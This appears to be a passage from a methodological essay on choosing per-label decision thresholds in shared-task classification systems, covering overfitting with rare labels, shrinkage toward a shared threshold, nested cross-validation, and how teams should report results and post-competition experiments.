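Abusaleh and colleagues attribute the four-point gap to mild overfitting, but that is a large gap to get from fitting five thresholds. They report that separate thresholds gained at most 0.8 points over a single one on the folds used for tuning, so a single threshold must have scored at least 38.6 on those folds. That score should be only slightly too high, because it comes from fitting one number to 1,125 sentences. If so, the separate thresholds may have made the system two or three points worse on new sentences. A nested score for the single threshold would settle this, but the team doesn't give one.

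The two estimates also put different versions first. Scoring on the same folds favours the submitted version by 0.1 points, while nested scoring favours the version with separate categories by 0.5. When the team retrained and resubmitted the version with separate categories, the official test score rose from 40.91 to 42.00. Nested scoring therefore identified the better version, though margins this small could easily be luck. The test scores don't show which estimate was more accurate, because the official metric averages over dialects and the team's own metric pooled them.

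### A class with four development examples

Suppose that 4 of 500 development memes have a rare label, as with "exclusion" in ArGuard's A2, and that a model gives those four memes scores of 0.92, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.08. Some memes without the label also score highly. The table shows F1 for thresholds just below each of the four scores. The last column shows what would happen if the third meme had scored 0.05 instead of 0.36, with everything else unchanged:

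| Threshold just below | Memes flagged | True cases found | F1 | F1 if the third meme scored 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.400 | **0.400** |
| 0.41 | 8 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.36 | 10 | 3 | **0.429** | 0.308 |
| 0.08 | 60 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.095 |

One meme moves the best threshold from about 0.36 to about 0.92. At the higher threshold, the system would flag about one meme instead of ten on a similar test set. Yet with the original scores, switching between the two thresholds changes the macro-F1 over ten labels by only 0.003.

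Lipton and colleagues show how much data it can take to avoid such mistakes. If a model's scores are unrelated to a label, the best threshold flags every item. But if the tuning set has fewer than (1 − b)/b² items, where b is the share of items with the label, flagging only the top-scoring item looks better whenever that item happens to have the label. For a label on 4 of 500 items, b is 0.008, so the tuning set would need about 15,500 items to rule this out.

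The simplest remedy is a shared threshold, chosen using the examples of all labels together. In theory, separate thresholds are best for macro-F1. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) tested both on three datasets, and the results mostly agreed with the theory. On the smallest dataset, however, with six labels and at most about 400 tuning examples, the shared threshold did better even on macro-averaged scores. This is limited evidence, but most moderation teams are in a similar situation. A shared threshold works badly if the scores for different labels are on very different scales, for example after a cascade has reduced only some of them.

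Shrinkage is a compromise that moves each label's own threshold towards the shared one:

threshold = w × own threshold + (1 − w) × shared threshold, with w = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of examples with the label, and m is a constant the team chooses on the inner folds. If m is 20 and the shared threshold is 0.45, a label with four examples gets a w of 1/6. Its threshold moves only from 0.44 to 0.53 when the third meme's score changes. A label with 180 examples has a w of 0.9 and mostly keeps its own threshold.

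Oguntade used a stricter version in POLAR, keeping each label's threshold within 0.15 of the shared one. In the example, a search between 0.30 and 0.60 would pick about 0.35 with the original scores and about 0.40 after the change. Limiting the range doesn't remove the risk, since Oguntade's test scores were still well below the tuned validation scores.

The team can also pool the folds, choosing the threshold on the cross-validation scores of all labelled posts. ArGuard's training and development sets together have 14 exclusion memes, which is still few but much better than four. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers* that an older method, which chooses a threshold in each fold and averages them, easily overfits when a label is rare. In the correction they describe, if a label's F1 is below a set minimum, the threshold becomes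 the highest score in the validation data, so the system hardly ever assigns the label. Similarly, in ChildSafeAds, Steigerwald and colleagues never assigned a label that had no examples in the validation fold, and they used the higher threshold when two scored equally well.

### What should a system paper report?

Readers need to know how much the score varies when the team retrains the system. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs with different random seeds. In A2, Khelili and Abdeli report three runs with test scores of 0.3107, 0.3127 and 0.3142, the highest being the official one. All three used the same seed, so the scores would probably vary more with different seeds. TTLab's submitted configuration scored 40.8 on the 138 development sentences in one comparison and 38.9 in another, after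 the team retrained it. That difference is larger than most improvements such papers report.

A paper should also report the score before and after label assignment, on development and test data, as Khelili and Abdeli do. If label assignment has several steps, such as their cascade and thresholds, the paper should report a score for each one. Paschalides and colleagues used a separate control to isolate the threshold's effect.

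Participants can report how many variants they tried and how many submissions they made, so that readers can judge how much selection may have inflated a score. For ChildSafeAds, Steigerwald and colleagues report a pool of 1,149 configurations and describe all five uploads, including the unsuccessful ones. They also warn that their cross-validation scores are too high. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment* identifies a score that did not come from nested cross-validation and advises against comparing it with scores that did.

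Finally, participants can report official results separately from experiments run after the organisers released the test labels. Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) do this in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* for POLAR's English Subtask 1. Their submitted system scored 0.7664 and came 52nd of 60 on the leaderboard they cite. After the competition, they switched to a larger model, revised some training labels, and reached 0.8162 on the same test set. They state in both the abstract and the results table that they did not submit this system. Without that statement, a reader could easily rank it just behind the third-placed team, which scored 0.818 without being able to test variants on the true labels.

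According to their appendix, 0.8162 is the best score from nine settings for the last stage of training, all evaluated on the test set. The nine scores average 0.8113, and the system scored 0.8097 before that stage. The stage therefore added 0.65 points with the best setting but only 0.16 on average. Most of the five-point improvement came from the earlier changes. Adding to the abstract that this score is the best of nine would make it more informative.

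### Can a careful team lose to a less careful one?

Teams that can see their test scores can improve their rank by tuning to them. In ChildSafeAds, the Nürnberg team's second upload did best in cross-validation and had a mean test score of 0.697. For its last upload, the team combined the parts of earlier uploads that had scored best on the test set, which raised its score to 0.708 and earned third place. The team "runner" came fourth with 0.702, having gained 2.2 points from its one look at the test leaderboard. The Nürnberg team would have finished behind runner if it alone had ignored its test scores, but ahead if both teams had.

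When test scores are hidden, an inflated development score doesn't improve a team's ranking. Choosing a system on more data should then give better results on average, though not in every competition. The Nürnberg team won all four GermEval subtasks after selecting its systems mainly by cross-validation, but its official scores are the best of six submissions per subtask. If it had submitted only the system with the highest cross-validation score, two of the four results would have been the same. Besides the loss on types of violence, its score for attacks on Germany's democratic order would have fallen from 71.6 to 64.4. The paper doesn't give rivals' scores, so we can't tell whether the team would still have won.

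Participants who tune their thresholds carefully may score almost as well as rivals with an unfair advantage. Lin and colleagues found that in hundreds of papers on classifying members of networks, researchers had given their systems the number of labels for each test item. With one common method on a network of bloggers, this gave a macro-F1 of 0.276. Without that information, thresholds chosen by cross-validation gave 0.269 and a fixed threshold gave 0.208. The gap between using the label counts and using cross-validated thresholds was larger on micro-F1, at 0.417 against 0.390, but the team had not tuned the thresholds for that metric.

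If the task allows a quota or another method that uses the whole test set, a team can enter that version and also report the score of its fixed rule. The ChildSafeAds results do something similar for thylinao's hand-set labels. The team keeps its rank, and a platform can see which score to expect on new posts.
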